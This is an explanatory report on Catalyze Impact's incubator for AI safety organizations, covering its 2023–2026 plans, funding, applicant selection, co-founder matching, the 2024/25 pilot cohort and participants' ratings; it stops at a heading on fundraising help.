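# Catalyze Impact's incubation program for AI safety organizations: selection, co-founder matching and support

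## What the program is and how its design changed from 2023 to 2026

Catalyze Impact is a nonprofit that helps people start organizations working on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. It mainly runs an incubator, a program for people who want to found an organization but often have no team, legal entity or money yet. Participants look for a co-founder, work out what their organization will do, and meet advisors and possible donors. The best-documented version is a pilot that ran from November 2024 to February 2025, first online and then in London, with a cohort of eleven organizations.

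### Who started it

Alexandra Bos started Catalyze Impact in 2023 and advertised for a co-founder, with a deadline of 8 June. In the advertisement, Bos listed a recent degree in governance, economics and development, a year and a half leading the TEDxLeidenUniversity team, and reaching the last selection round of Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for new charities. Bos also acknowledged having little technical background.

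By late 2023 the core team had three members, whom Catalyze Impact introduced in a proposal on Manifund, a website where projects ask for donations. One was Kay Kozaronek, who had worked in business consulting and technical AI safety research and had co-founded a research group called Cadenza Labs. Another was Gábor Szórád, who had 15 years of operational experience and had run teams of 5 to 8,200 people. Stan van Wingerden of the research organization Timaeus and the independent researcher Magdalena Wache sat on the board of Catalyze Impact's foundation. The two advisors were Jan-Willem van Putten, co-founder of Training for Good, and Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS. MATS trains people to do AI safety research, and Bos had its graduates in mind from the beginning.

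### The bottleneck argument

The case for Catalyze Impact starts from a shortage of AI safety jobs for trained people. In its 2023 advertisement, Catalyze estimated that only 100 to 300 people worldwide were doing AI safety research, although many more wanted to. Research organizations had trouble growing, so they had almost no openings.

Bos's first remedy was for Catalyze to support independent researchers, who live on grants and have no employer, rather than to create organizations. Catalyze would help them raise money, find mentors and stay productive, and would formally employ some of them to take over their paperwork. Bos planned to start piloting this service in July 2023.

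Within months, Catalyze Impact had changed its proposed solution while keeping the same premises. Its late-2023 proposal treated independent research as part of the problem. Trained people fell back on it, or took jobs outside the field, because nobody was hiring them. Senior people in other fields stayed away because living from grant to grant is a poor option for someone with a mortgage and a family. Catalyze did not expect existing groups to create enough jobs soon, since growth is hard and not always right for a given group. It therefore looked to new organizations to create them, and expected these organizations to bring a wider range of research approaches as well.

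Catalyze published little evidence for this. It had compared dozens of possible interventions and talked to people who wanted to found organizations, but it shared only a condensed version of its reasoning. When a reader of the 2023 advertisement asked how many MATS graduates had failed to find research positions, Bos answered that MATS was still compiling its results. Kidd gave more useful evidence on Catalyze Impact's Manifund page, where he wrote that many MATS participants and alumni wanted to found organizations, but most had no entrepreneurial experience and few suitable co-founders in their networks. An incubator can address both problems directly. Kidd was not a neutral source, though. He disclosed that he advised Catalyze without pay and that funders might judge MATS partly by what its alumni founded.

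The sharpest criticism came in the comments on Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program*, a call for people to express interest. A commenter, Joe, agreed that a great world would have many more AI safety organizations, but argued that this does not mean the world improves if many new ones start, and still less if someone deliberately causes them to start. Joe noted that the value of such organizations can vary by orders of magnitude and can be negative. An incubator makes every kind of organization somewhat easier to found, Joe argued, so the easiest kinds may still come first, and those tend to duplicate existing work. Joe also worried that pressure on founders to show a finished agenda within a few months selects against unfamiliar ideas, and estimated that six months of real exploration would take something like two years of guaranteed funding.

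Another commenter claimed that the leading AI companies had grown out of attempts to found safety organizations. A third disagreed, saying that Anthropic, for example, had set out from the start to build large models. Catalyze Impact still took the risk of drift seriously, and replied that it would select participants for their values and help founders choose charters, legal structures and investors that made drift harder.

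Joe's objection is a good one. The bottleneck argument is a reason to want more jobs, but you can't tell from the number of new organizations whether they are good. Catalyze agreed that the points were valid and promised to consider them. Its 2023 plan already included a panel of outside experts to judge research proposals, which is at least an attempt to choose research directions as well as people.

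By September 2025 Catalyze Impact was making a different argument, saying in a hiring post that funding existed and that the key shortage was of talented founders. This is compatible with the earlier argument, since a lack of founders would explain a lack of organizations and so a lack of jobs. But the newer argument doesn't depend on how many researchers an organization hires, so even a three-person company can count as a success. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, also claims in *Incubator Week* that the field needs more founders. It offers a five-day trial of founding in San Francisco, with up to $200,000 in grants.

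### From a $635,000 plan to a smaller pilot

In late 2023, Catalyze Impact planned a three-month program, with one month online for lectures and joint assignments and two months in London, preferably at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety groups. It wanted up to 20 participants, including at least eight researchers and eight entrepreneurs. It budgeted $635,000, of which almost half was for participants' housing and stipends, $139,000 was for eight months of salaries for four full-time staff, and $83,000 was a 15% buffer.

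| Version | Length and place | People | Scope | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-2023 plan | 1 month online, 2 in London | Up to 20 | Technical research organizations | $635,000 budget |
| 2024 call for applications | November–December online, January in London | No number given | Technical research organizations | About $130,000 raised by mid-2024 |
| Pilot, 2024/25 | November to February, online then London | Over 200 applicants, eleven organizations | Wider: also hardware, legal support, fellowships | Total cost not published |
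| September 2025 plan | Several programs a year from 2026 | No number given | A different gap in the field each time | Budget not published |
| Program page, March 2026 | One-to-one support, no cohort dates | About 15 organizations to date | AI safety, security and resilience | Budget not published |

The program's start date slipped repeatedly. Catalyze first aimed for the first quarter of 2024, then moved this to the second quarter in its call for expressions of interest. In mid-2024 Bos expected to begin around August, but the program opened in November. The call also added a third phase of individual coaching and fundraising help after the London phase.

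A shortage of money constrained the program. Catalyze had $30,000 from the grantmaker Lightspeed, awarded in August 2023, and raised about $16,000 on Manifund, which it spent mainly on salaries and on keeping the organization running until it could fund the pilot. In a mid-2024 update on Manifund, Bos reported that Catalyze had raised about $130,000, enough for "an adjusted version" of the program. That was a fifth of the original budget and half of the $260,000 that Catalyze had set as the minimum for attempting a reduced version. Catalyze may have raised more before November, but Bos's later report on the pilot gives no total.

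In its 2023 proposal, Catalyze named four possible savings and the harm it feared from each, so the program it eventually ran can be checked against those concerns.

The first cut, moving more of the program online, clearly happened. Catalyze Impact's 2024 call for applications, with a deadline of 8 September, put Phase 1 online in November and December and Phase 2 in London in January. That schedule reduced the time in London from two months to one. Catalyze had warned in 2023 that people judge potential co-founders better, work together more efficiently, and make far more contacts in the field when they are in person.

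Catalyze had also considered taking 16 people instead of 20. It thought this could badly reduce the number of successful organizations, because participants would have fewer people to choose from and a smaller share would find a co-founder. It is hard to tell whether the pilot was smaller, because Catalyze announced the number of organizations, eleven, but not the number of participants. Twenty people in pairs would form only ten organizations, but several of the eleven had a single named founder, and at least one, TamperSec, was already under way. Its founder had been working on it full-time since September 2024.

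A third option was to run for two months instead of three. Catalyze feared that this would leave founders too little time to prepare their first fundraising round and would put off senior people who need financial security. It seems not to have shortened the program, since the pilot ran from November to February. The last option was to have participants find and pay for their own housing in London, which Catalyze thought some could not afford.

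Ryan Kidd, who had a budget to give away as a regrantor on Manifund, had recommended starting small for a different reason. He doubted that there was yet enough senior research talent to fill many viable organizations. He decided to give Catalyze $15,000, three months of its costs at the time, and advised it to run a minimal version of the program first. Catalyze could then see how good the founders and projects were, and whether donors and venture capitalists wanted to fund them, before spending heavily on a large program. He also noted that Bos and Kozaronek had little experience building organizations, and that nobody on the core team had much experience judging AI safety grants.

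The pilot was closer to Kidd's advice than to Catalyze's original ambition, more likely because Catalyze lacked money than because Kidd had persuaded it. Catalyze had been testing small parts of the idea. By mid-2024 it had run a one-week product design sprint with a new organization that evaluates AI models, held regular advice sessions with other founders, and introduced them to possible co-founders and donors. About 25 people attended a dinner in London, and about 40 attended a question-and-answer session with three founders. Around 130 people had expressed interest in the coming program.

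### What the pilot became

In 2024 Catalyze Impact was still recruiting for technical research organizations, but the eleven organizations it announced after the pilot covered a wider range, and at least three were companies. Wiser Human and Luthien work on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to hold even if a model tries to get around them. Lyra Research and a company then operating in secret wanted to automate safety research. Anchor Research tests how AI agents behave over days or weeks, Live Theory is developing a new research method, and Aintelope looks for alignment techniques in biology. The other four fit the description of a technical research organization less well, or not at all: TamperSec builds tamper-detecting enclosures for AI hardware, Netholabs collects brain data from mice to emulate whole brains, More Light protects whistleblowers at AI companies, and AI Leadership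 Collective runs fellowships for those companies' employees.

This wider scope fits poorly with one of the 2023 plan's measures of success, which was research output such as four papers at leading machine learning conferences within two years. A hardware company or a legal support group could do its job well without publishing anything. The wider scope is consistent, though, with the later argument about a shortage of founders.

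### Expansion plans and one-to-one support

In September 2025 Catalyze Impact advertised for a program lead and a talent lead. It intended to run several programs a year from 2026, each aimed at a critical gap in the field. It planned to open a US office by the end of 2025 and strongly preferred that both people live in the San Francisco Bay Area, but candidates could work from London or remotely if they agreed to travel for one and a half to three months a year. They would be the organization's second or third hires and could grow into co-founder roles. The advertised salaries were roughly $75,000 to $150,000. Even at the low end, the two salaries would total about $150,000 a year, more than all the funding Catalyze had reported raising by mid-2024.

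Funders' records show one sizeable grant to Catalyze from this period. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants mainly on behalf of the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $74,000 in general support. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows that $40,000 of this was an advance award and that the charity Ashgro receives the money on Catalyze's behalf. Given the date, the grant probably paid for work after the pilot. Catalyze does not appear in the 2024 or 2026 rounds on SFF's full list. Catalyze had also been applying to the Long-Term Future Fund in late 2023. That fund no longer takes applications, and its operator has launched the Transformative AI Fund to replace it, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

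There is no public record of a second cohort. Catalyze's program page as of 20 March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, lists no start date, application deadline or phases. Catalyze says there that it currently focuses on "highly customized" one-to-one support. It helps founders choose a problem to work on, introduces them to possible co-founders and advisors, and connects them with funders. Interested people contact Catalyze directly instead of applying to a round. Catalyze also runs public events, such as its *Q&A with Dewi Erwan on AI Safety Entrepreneurship and Founding BlueDot Impact*, which had 204 attendees in London and online, according to the event page.

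On its March 2026 page, Catalyze counts about 15 organizations incubated to date, roughly four more than the 11 in the pilot. It does not name the additional organizations, say how it supported them, or explain why individual support replaced the several programs a year it had announced six months earlier. The word "currently" on the page leaves open the possibility that cohorts will return. The service now looks much like Catalyze's work in early 2024, when it advised founders individually because it could not yet pay for a cohort.

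## How applicants are chosen and matched with co-founders

The 2024/25 pilot had a selection process, unlike today's one-to-one support. In its 2024 call for applications, Catalyze Impact asked for committed self-starters who saw preventing severe harm from AI as a priority. It also wanted people with a "scout mindset", who look for new information and arguments and change course when they find good reason to. Each applicant had to either have a preliminary plan for an AI safety research organization or be willing to work with someone who had one.

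Ideally, an applicant would also fit one of three profiles.

| Profile | Skills and experience | Knowledge of AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Research or engineering, for example a job in AI safety research, completion of MATS, or several AI research projects | Good |
| Operational or entrepreneurial generalist | Finance, law, hiring, contracts or internal systems, or having founded organizations | Reasonable, about the level of a BlueDot Impact introductory course |
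| All-rounder | A mix of technical and operational skills | At least reasonable |

A generalist could therefore get into the program with little more than an introductory course in AI safety. Catalyze expected the co-founder to supply the missing technical knowledge, since it wanted each founding team to have both business and technical knowledge.

The criteria had been stricter a year earlier. In its 2023 plan, Catalyze Impact wanted every researcher to bring a promising proposal, a strong understanding of AI safety and some aptitude for managing research. Generalists needed about two years of project management experience and ideally had already built a successful company. The plan had no all-rounder category. Everyone also had to be easy to work with, because Catalyze thought poor co-founder fit was one of the more likely reasons for a new organization to fail.

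By 2024 a researcher could join someone else's plan, and Catalyze encouraged people who were unsure whether they qualified to apply. It may have relaxed the rules because it worried about finding too few researchers with good proposals. In 2023 it had rated the risk of finding too few such researchers as medium and the risk of finding too few entrepreneurs as low.

Little is public about the application, but Ronak Mehta, a participant and MATS graduate, has described building a weighted factor model as part of it. Such a model scores options against several criteria, some weighted more heavily than others. The exercise helped Mehta decide what to found. Mehta wrote in *Coordinal: A Postmortem* (2026) that the model was rough but pointed to automating AI safety research, a direction Mehta had not really considered.

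### Who judged the ideas

Under the 2023 plan, staff would send promising applications to a panel of outside experts with diverse opinions. Proposals would need to have a clear path to impact, be able to scale, and seem promising to the panel. Catalyze was still setting up the panel at the time.

Ryan Kidd, the MATS co-director who advised Catalyze, recommended adding an advisory board member with substantial experience in AI safety grantmaking, who could help select applicants and projects. Ideally, Catalyze would also find someone experienced in judging dual-use research, which can make AI systems more capable as well as safer.

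Catalyze Impact has published no evidence that the panel ever met. It did not mention a panel in the 2024 call or in Alexandra Bos's later report on the pilot's results. The talent lead job it advertised in September 2025 included interviewing applicants and making final admission decisions "together with the rest of the team". Outside experts may have advised informally, but staff seem to have made the final decisions.

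The missing panel matters more for Catalyze than it would for Charity Entrepreneurship, which Catalyze named as its model. Charity Entrepreneurship screens applicants with test tasks, and its research team chooses the charity ideas for each cohort, so founders can start from an idea that researchers have already examined. Catalyze asked founders to bring their own ideas. This makes sense for technical research, where a project may depend on one person's skills, but whoever selects the founders is then also selecting the research directions. Catalyze's 2025 plan to aim each program at a specific gap in the field would have brought it closer to Charity Entrepreneurship's approach.

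The selectors also admitted projects well outside the call for technical research organizations. In the cohort that Catalyze Impact announced after the pilot, More Light was building a network of lawyers and security experts to protect people who speak up inside leading AI companies, and hoped to win reforms through legal pressure. AI Leadership Collective was planning a three-month fellowship for 25 employees of leading AI companies. Its two founders had backgrounds in building AI communities and in trust and safety, the work of limiting abuse on online platforms.

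Neither project is technical research in the ordinary sense. Catalyze did not explain when it widened the scope, or how it compared a legal defense network with a proposal for new AI evaluations. Both may well be good projects, but a panel of AI researchers would have been poorly placed to judge them. The wider scope called for a broader range of outside experts, and there is no sign that Catalyze recruited them.

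Joe warned in a comment on Catalyze Impact's call for expressions of interest that incubators favor the organizations that are easiest to found, and wanted Catalyze to concentrate on the hardest ones. It could, for example, spend a lot of effort on helping people make their obscure ideas understandable to others.

Joe also cared more about an organization's direction than its speed. A new organization can in principle start quickly and change course later, but he thought this was uncommon unless the founders were open to changing course from the outset. He therefore thought it much better to build a great organization slowly than a mediocre one quickly, especially since some of the same people might have built either.

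Some of Joe's advice was about selection. The most important kinds of progress in AI safety give little or no direct feedback, so an incubator has to rely on proxies, such as how promising an agenda looks. The most natural proxies tend to be the ones other funders already use, which puts neglected ideas at a disadvantage. Joe suggested trying several less obvious proxies and having more than one person devise them, since one person's proxies will all reflect the same misunderstandings.

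Catalyze Impact's two-sentence reply did not take up any of these suggestions individually.

Two of Catalyze's planned criteria, a clear path to impact and room to grow, could also have counted against unfamiliar ideas, because both are easier to demonstrate for an idea that experts already know. Diverse opinions on the panel might have helped if one enthusiastic expert could get an unfamiliar proposal through, but Catalyze did not say how it would combine the experts' views.

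Some of the cohort's ideas were hard to pitch, such as Netholabs's mouse-brain recordings and Live Theory's plan to have AI produce research tools and theories that adapt to their context. Luthien and Wiser Human, by contrast, worked on AI control, an area that the research group Redwood Research had already developed. There was duplication even within the cohort of eleven, as Lyra Research and the company then operating in secret were both building AI agents to automate safety research.

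### From joint projects to a team

Catalyze began matching co-founders at the admissions stage. It said in 2023 that it would choose participants who complemented each other and try to raise enough money for a larger cohort, so that everyone would have more potential partners.

In the online Phase 1, participants were to test how well they worked together, mainly through joint projects in which they would also develop the proposals for their organizations. The 2023 plan had tied such projects to lectures and workshops on subjects like managing research, raising money and hiring researchers.

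Toward the end of Phase 1, participants had to decide whether to commit to the co-founder they had found. Catalyze would also assess whether each pair was a good fit for Phase 2. In January, the teams would start building their organizations in London and continue to test whether they worked well together.

Participants had to commit to a co-founder earlier than Catalyze had first intended. In the 2023 plan, they would finish forming teams during two months together in London. Under the 2024 timetable, they had to choose after at most two months of online work, although Catalyze believed that people judge co-founders better in person. Some participants may have committed to a partner they had never met face to face. Continued testing in London was a sensible safeguard, but anyone who discovered a bad match there had only a few weeks to find someone else.

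Catalyze has not said how many projects each person did, who decided the pairings, or what it looked for in a pair. Several founders finished the London phase without a co-founder, so Catalyze must have made exceptions to the requirement for a pair or applied it loosely.

Charity Entrepreneurship has described a more structured process. Each week for about five weeks, participants told staff which ideas and co-founders they preferred, and their answers influenced the next week's projects. Staff then recommended teams based on these preferences and likely impact, and the teams spent the last three weeks on a proposal. Because the ideas come from the incubator, two people who get on well can look for one that suits both. A Catalyze participant who chose a partner with a firm research plan would in practice often have to accept the plan too.

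AI Safety Founders, a community for people starting organizations in the field, puts more weight on shared interests and speed. At an earlier matching event in San Francisco with 50 attendees, it grouped people working on similar problems. Its two-week co-founding sprint, also in San Francisco, was due to start on 3 December 2026 with 30 participants.

The organizers put the sprint together in about a week, after hearing that they had funding. keesbrinkmans (2026) wrote in *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* that recruiting and vetting participants was unexpectedly the hardest part. Advertising everywhere brought five sign-ups in the first two days, three of them spam. Emailing suitable people directly worked much better, and the organizers eventually had to turn away some strong candidates. Catalyze had also headhunted before its pilot.

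It is too early to know whether any of the sprint's pairs will last. Participants work together in person from the beginning, which Catalyze could not offer in Phase 1, but they have only two weeks instead of several months. Two weeks is probably enough to rule out an obviously bad partner, but much less likely to show how two people behave when money runs short or they start to want different things.

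### How many participants found a co-founder

In 2023, Catalyze set a demanding target for at least three in five participants to find a co-founder through the program and still be working with that person four months after it ended. It has not published a result. Bos's report on the pilot includes participants' ratings, and 66% said that their time in Phase 1 was at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. That is a good rating, but participants could have given it without finding a co-founder.

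The list of organizations gives a rough idea of how many founders had co-founders. Catalyze Impact named a single founder for seven of the eleven organizations: the company operating in secret, TamperSec, More Light, Lyra Research, Luthien, Live Theory and Anchor Research. Wiser Human, Aintelope and AI Leadership Collective each had two founders, and Netholabs had three. In total, nine of the 16 founders had a co-founder.

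Nine out of 16 is 56%, just below the target, but some of the nine almost certainly knew each other already. By the end of the pilot, Netholabs was planning its third animal research facility and a tenfold expansion of its existing recording arenas. Its three founders could hardly have got that far if they had first met online in November. Aintelope had a legal entity in Germany and team members in several countries, which also suggests an existing group, though less conclusively.

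It is unclear how the founders of Wiser Human and AI Leadership Collective met. Francesca Gomez of Wiser Human praised the weekly feedback and the introductions in London. Cecilia Callas of AI Leadership Collective said the program helped "my co-founder and I" succeed faster, but didn't say whether Catalyze had brought them together. Of the four graduates whose testimonials Bos published, only Mehta mentioned co-founder matching.

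By then, Mehta had teamed up with Jacques Thibodeau, the founder of the company operating in secret. If these two count and the three Netholabs founders do not, eight of the 16, or half, had a partner they might have met through Catalyze. The true share was probably lower, because Aintelope's founders may have met earlier and the list omits any participants who left without an organization. Catalyze therefore probably missed its target.

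Having only one founder does not make the seven single-founder projects failures. TamperSec was under way before the program began, and about four people were already spending much of their time on Live Theory's research. Such founders may have come for advice, contacts and money more than for a co-founder. The pilot was therefore partly a program for existing projects, so the number of organizations is a poor measure of how well the matching worked.

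### Mehta and Thibodeau

Only one partnership is publicly documented from beginning to end. Mehta joined the pilot after quitting a job as a machine learning engineer, and began working with another participant. They split up toward the end of January 2025, during the London phase. If Catalyze kept to its timetable, the two had already committed to each other and passed its assessment. In that case, Phase 1 failed to reveal the problem, but further testing revealed it before they had built much together.

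Mehta then started working with Thibodeau, who was looking for $400,000 for three technical co-founders and other startup costs. The cohort list still shows them separately, Mehta with Lyra Research and Thibodeau with the company operating in secret. Their projects soon merged into Coordinal Research, which described itself on Manifund as the former Lyra Research, merging with a project called Vectis AI, and said that its team had formed during the Catalyze program.

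Judging by Catalyze's profiles, one would expect co-founders to differ much more than Mehta and Thibodeau did. Mehta had a doctorate in machine learning and computer science. Thibodeau had been a data scientist and was an independent AI safety researcher. Both had been through MATS, and both wanted to automate research. Thibodeau, who had been a founder before, became chief executive, and Mehta became chief technology officer. Neither had a background mainly in operations or management.

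By August 2025, Thibodeau and Mehta were building separate prototypes. Thibodeau's was closer to a set of tools for making researchers more productive, while Mehta's was a system that would carry out research from start to finish. They separated in October. Mehta declined to give the reasons and said that both had acted in good faith, so it would be wrong to attribute the split to their similar backgrounds. The partnership still met Catalyze's target, lasting about eight months after the pilot ended in February, twice as long as required.

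In November Mehta started again with a new partner, Leo, whom Mehta had met around the time of the October split. The two spent a lot of time outside Catalyze's program checking that they agreed, but parted in late January 2026. Mehta concluded that both splits were right and should have come sooner, or that working alone from the start might have been better. Mehta thinks the standard advice to have a co-founder is partly a way for funders to protect themselves.

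Mehta's own account also includes a good reason to have a co-founder. Mehta, often working alone, was trying to run an organization, do the research and build the cloud systems, and called this three jobs. A partner with operational experience, the kind of person Catalyze had hoped to pair with researchers, could have taken over at least one of them.

Mehta's choice of direction was also a problem, and a better partner would not have solved it. The application exercise had led Mehta to an area that looked neglected. By May 2026, when announcing that Coordinal was winding down, Mehta believed that the leading AI companies build most such tools anyway, and faster than an outside group can. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had already made an early version of Mehta's system redundant. Mehta had spent about 18 months, and gone through three co-founders, on a direction that others were already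 going to pursue, which was close to what Joe had warned about.

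## The London phase, mentors and stipends

In January 2025, the founders who had made it through the online phase came to London for a month to start building their organizations. Catalyze Impact left most of the work to them. According to its 2024 call for applications, co-founders would take their organization's next steps and prepare to raise money. They could also go to office hours with mentors and advisors and use other outside support.

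This was looser than Catalyze Impact's 2023 plan, which was to continue its workshops in London. One possible topic was building a theory of change, an account of how an organization's work should lead to the result it wants. Catalyze has not published a timetable for the pilot, so it is unclear how many of these workshops took place.

A single syllabus would have suited few of the founders because their organizations were at different stages and doing different work. According to profiles Catalyze Impact published after the program, Luthien was still improving a proof of concept for its AI control software, TamperSec had already built two versions of its hardware, and AI Leadership Collective was finishing a curriculum and recruiting mentors for its own fellows.

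Francesca Gomez of Wiser Human described weekly sessions with the Catalyze team and its mentors, who gave candid feedback on the project. By the end, Wiser Human had a roadmap and had written material that it later used in larger grant applications.

### Why Catalyze wanted everyone in one place

Catalyze expected contacts to be the largest benefit of meeting in person. It wrote in 2023 that exposure to London's AI safety groups would help "tremendously" with making them. It had in mind groups such as the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, the AI safety company Conjecture, and the British government's AI taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute.

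Several of them were already working from LISA, the shared office where Catalyze held the London phase. LISA opened in September 2023. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, listed Apollo, BlueDot Impact and the interpretability company Leap Labs among the tenants, along with training programs such as ARENA, which teaches engineering skills for AI safety. LISA's strategy overview also lists the research programs PIBBSS and Pivotal. Residents have desks, meeting rooms, meals and talks by well-known researchers.

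Fox and colleagues also explained how a shared office helps a very small organization. Its staff can have a ten-minute chat with someone who will look for flaws in their latest idea, get help with software, and discuss sensitive research more freely than in an ordinary coworking space. They can also hear speakers who would be unlikely to visit a two-person office. These advantages are plausible, but Fox and colleagues run LISA and offered no measurements. Ryan Kidd, who advised Catalyze, was also a co-founder and board member of LISA. He disclosed this when recommending his grant to Catalyze, and said he received no income from LISA.

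LISA's residents are mostly people with a record of good AI safety research. A generalist who had taken only an introductory course would probably have struggled to get a desk there without the program, so it may have been especially useful to such founders.

The London contacts were less useful to founders who then went home. Only four of the eleven organizations listed London as a base in their profiles, and one of those, More Light, also listed San Francisco. Five others listed bases in the United States. A researcher met over lunch at LISA can still help by video call, but a founder who leaves loses the daily contact that Fox and colleagues describe. Catalyze's later preference for staff in the San Francisco Bay Area makes sense given where its founders ended up.

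Catalyze had budgeted $41,000 for two months of office and venue space, and hoped to reduce this through partnerships. It has not said what it paid LISA for the pilot. LISA hosts a limited number of short-term visitors for free and charges long-term residents at varying rates. It also depends on donors. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of £1,268,000 in March 2025, after earlier support in July 2024. If Catalyze got a discount, LISA's donors were in effect paying for part of the pilot.

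### Who advised the founders

Catalyze's own team ran the program and took part in the weekly sessions, and mentors and advisors from outside the organization also helped the founders. Gomez described the mentors as experts in AI safety. In its 2023 plan, Catalyze also wanted to refer founders to people who could give business, scientific or legal advice, and in 2024 it promised access to industry experts and experienced entrepreneurs. It never defined the difference between a mentor and an advisor, and some people may have been both.

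The advisory board's two members, Kidd and one other, advised Catalyze on its own work, such as selecting applicants. They may also have spoken to founders, but being on the board did not make them mentors. Catalyze also had a foundation board, whose members helped make Catalyze's important decisions.

Catalyze thanked the pilot's mentors and advisors as a group without naming them. Its program page from March 2026, which Longterm Wiki preserved, is more specific about the experts whom founders can now meet in private office hours and question-and-answer sessions:

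- Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI, which studies the trajectory and impact of AI
- Chris Akin, chief operating officer of Apollo Research
- Eric Ho, chief executive and co-founder of Goodfire, an interpretability company that raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion

These three are well placed to advise a founder on hiring researchers or running a growing technical organization. Ho had also founded a recruiting company before Goodfire, and Akin had led several social impact businesses. They may not have advised the pilot, though, and Catalyze does not say how often they are available. People running their own organizations can probably spare only a few hours at a time, so founders would still need someone at Catalyze to follow their progress each week.

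### Stipends and housing

In 2023 Catalyze budgeted $146,000 for three months of stipends for 20 people, about $2,400 each per month. It called this "already quite low", but it also intended to pay for housing in London ($149,000), travel ($24,000) and daily lunches ($18,000). The housing budget came to about $3,700 per person per month, so the stipend would not have covered rent at that price.

For the pilot, Catalyze offered a "requestable" stipend, which presumably means participants had to ask for it. The amount and the number of recipients are not public, nor is whether Catalyze paid for anyone's housing.

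Catalyze would have struggled to pay for the original package. At the 2023 rates, one month of stipends and housing for the 16 founders it later named would have cost about $99,000, most of the roughly $130,000 it had reported raising by mid-2024. Giving stipends on request would have made the money last longer, since founders with savings could leave it for those without.

When the stipend is unspecified, applicants may have to decide whether to quit a job before knowing how much support to expect. That does little to reassure the senior people Catalyze had worried about putting off. Charity Entrepreneurship also adjusts its stipends to individual needs, but gives applicants a range. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, most take $2,000 to $5,000 a month, and it pays for travel and accommodation during the in-person parts. Catalyze's planned stipend was near the bottom of that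 range. On its 2026 page, Catalyze still offers founders a stipend so that they can work full-time, again without stating an amount.

### A year's salary instead

GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) advertises a much more generous arrangement. GovAI, which researches AI governance and trains people for policy work, employs a founder for 12 months, arranges about $150,000 in seed funding through partner funders, and takes no equity.

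| Arrangement | Length | Income | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze's 2023 plan | 3 months | About $2,400 a month | Paid for two months in London |
| Catalyze's pilot | November to February | Stipend on request, amount not public | Not public |
| Charity Entrepreneurship | Mostly online, two weeks in London | Usually $2,000–5,000 a month | Paid during in-person parts |
| GovAI residency | 12 months | Typically £70,000–£113,500 a year in London, $80,000–$180,000 in Washington | None listed |

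GovAI's salaries and Catalyze's support differ more in how long the money lasts than in how much it is worth each month. The lowest typical London salary at GovAI is worth roughly $7,600 a month before tax, at about $1.30 to the pound. Under Catalyze's 2023 plan, the stipend and housing together would have been worth about $6,200 a month in London.

A Catalyze founder in the pilot had a few weeks in London to build something, then had to find money quickly. Anyone who had left a job, as Ronak Mehta had, took a considerable personal risk. A GovAI resident, by contrast, has a year to test an idea and can drop it halfway through without losing the salary. GovAI expects some residents to change direction, and accepts a deliberate decision not to launch anything as a good outcome. The residency is closer to the slow exploration that Joe, who commented on Catalyze's early plans, had wanted.

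In return, the founder spends the year as GovAI's employee, and GovAI expects them to work on AI governance and safety, particularly where it is well placed to help. GovAI offers introductions to potential co-founders but does not advertise a cohort of people looking for one. The residency would cost about $240,000 for one founder on the lowest London salary, including the seed funding. GovAI's offer is clearly better for someone with an idea and no savings, but Catalyze could spread a small budget across many more people, including some who had not yet found an idea.

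### How participants rated the program

Of the participants, 66% rated Phase 1 as at least 3 times as valuable as how they would otherwise have spent the time. At the end of Phase 2, 85% gave a rating that high. On average, participants estimated that the program had accelerated their progress as founders by about 11 months in total.

These very good ratings suggest that most respondents were glad they came and that the London phase did not disappoint them. But the ratings are participants' own guesses about what would have happened without the program. Catalyze had no comparison group, such as applicants it narrowly rejected, and has not published the number of respondents. If there were 20, each person would account for five percentage points.

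The rise from 66% to 85% may reflect who left after Phase 1 rather than London being the better half. Phase 1 ended with a decision about who should continue, and people who had not found a good co-founder were more likely to leave. Suppose 35 people answered the first survey and 23 of them, or 66%, gave a high rating. If eight of the other 12 then left and nobody changed their mind, the high ratings in the second survey would be 23 out of 27, or 85%.

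The 11-month figure is even harder to interpret. In its September 2025 hiring post, Catalyze Impact wrote that the program had "either enabled the founding" of participants' organizations or accelerated their progress by an average of 11 months. Founders whose organizations would not have existed without the program cannot sensibly give a number of months, and Catalyze did not explain how it counted them. The average could be too low if it left them out, or too high if it assigned them a large number. Other founders had to separate the program's effect from that of other support. TamperSec, for example, had also received support from Impact Academy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a program run by the startup investor Entrepreneur First.

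Participants also had a reason to give generous ratings, because Catalyze was introducing them to possible donors and some were probably still hoping for funding when they answered. Their ratings may have been honest, but an outside evaluator asking the same questions some months later might have heard more criticism.

The 2023 plan included two targets that would have been useful to report on. Catalyze wanted more than 80% of graduates to recommend the program to others, and it wanted participants to meet an average of at least 20 new people in AI safety whom they would feel comfortable asking for a favor. It has published no result for either. The 85% figure measures something else, so it does not show that Catalyze met the first target. That target was also muddled, because Catalyze equated it with an average "Net Promoter Score" above 8, but the score is normally the percentage of enthusiastic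 respondents minus the percentage of unenthusiastic ones. The contacts target was better because it was specific and directly tested one of the main reasons for going to London.

Alexandra Bos published testimonials from four graduates chosen by Catalyze. All four had raised money or were working on projects that had, so they are unlikely to be typical, but their comments are more useful for showing which parts of the program founders valued. Jai Dhyani of Luthien, an experienced engineer, had started with "no idea how to build a company or a non-profit" and credited Catalyze with structure, information and connections. Gomez valued the feedback, the introductions and the sense of accountability. Mehta appreciated the time and space to work full-time on proofs of concept, and thought that other founders' commitment to AI safety made the program better than an ordinary startup incubator.

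Mehta also could not imagine Coordinal Research existing without Catalyze. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that Coordinal was a good idea, and Mehta has since announced that the organization is winding down.

Cecilia Callas praised the advisors and the company of other AI safety founders. Soon after the program, Callas's project seems to have changed from the planned fellowship to AI safety communications. Callas said perhaps the most important result was learning that both co-founders could build careers in AI safety.

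## Help with fundraising and legal setup

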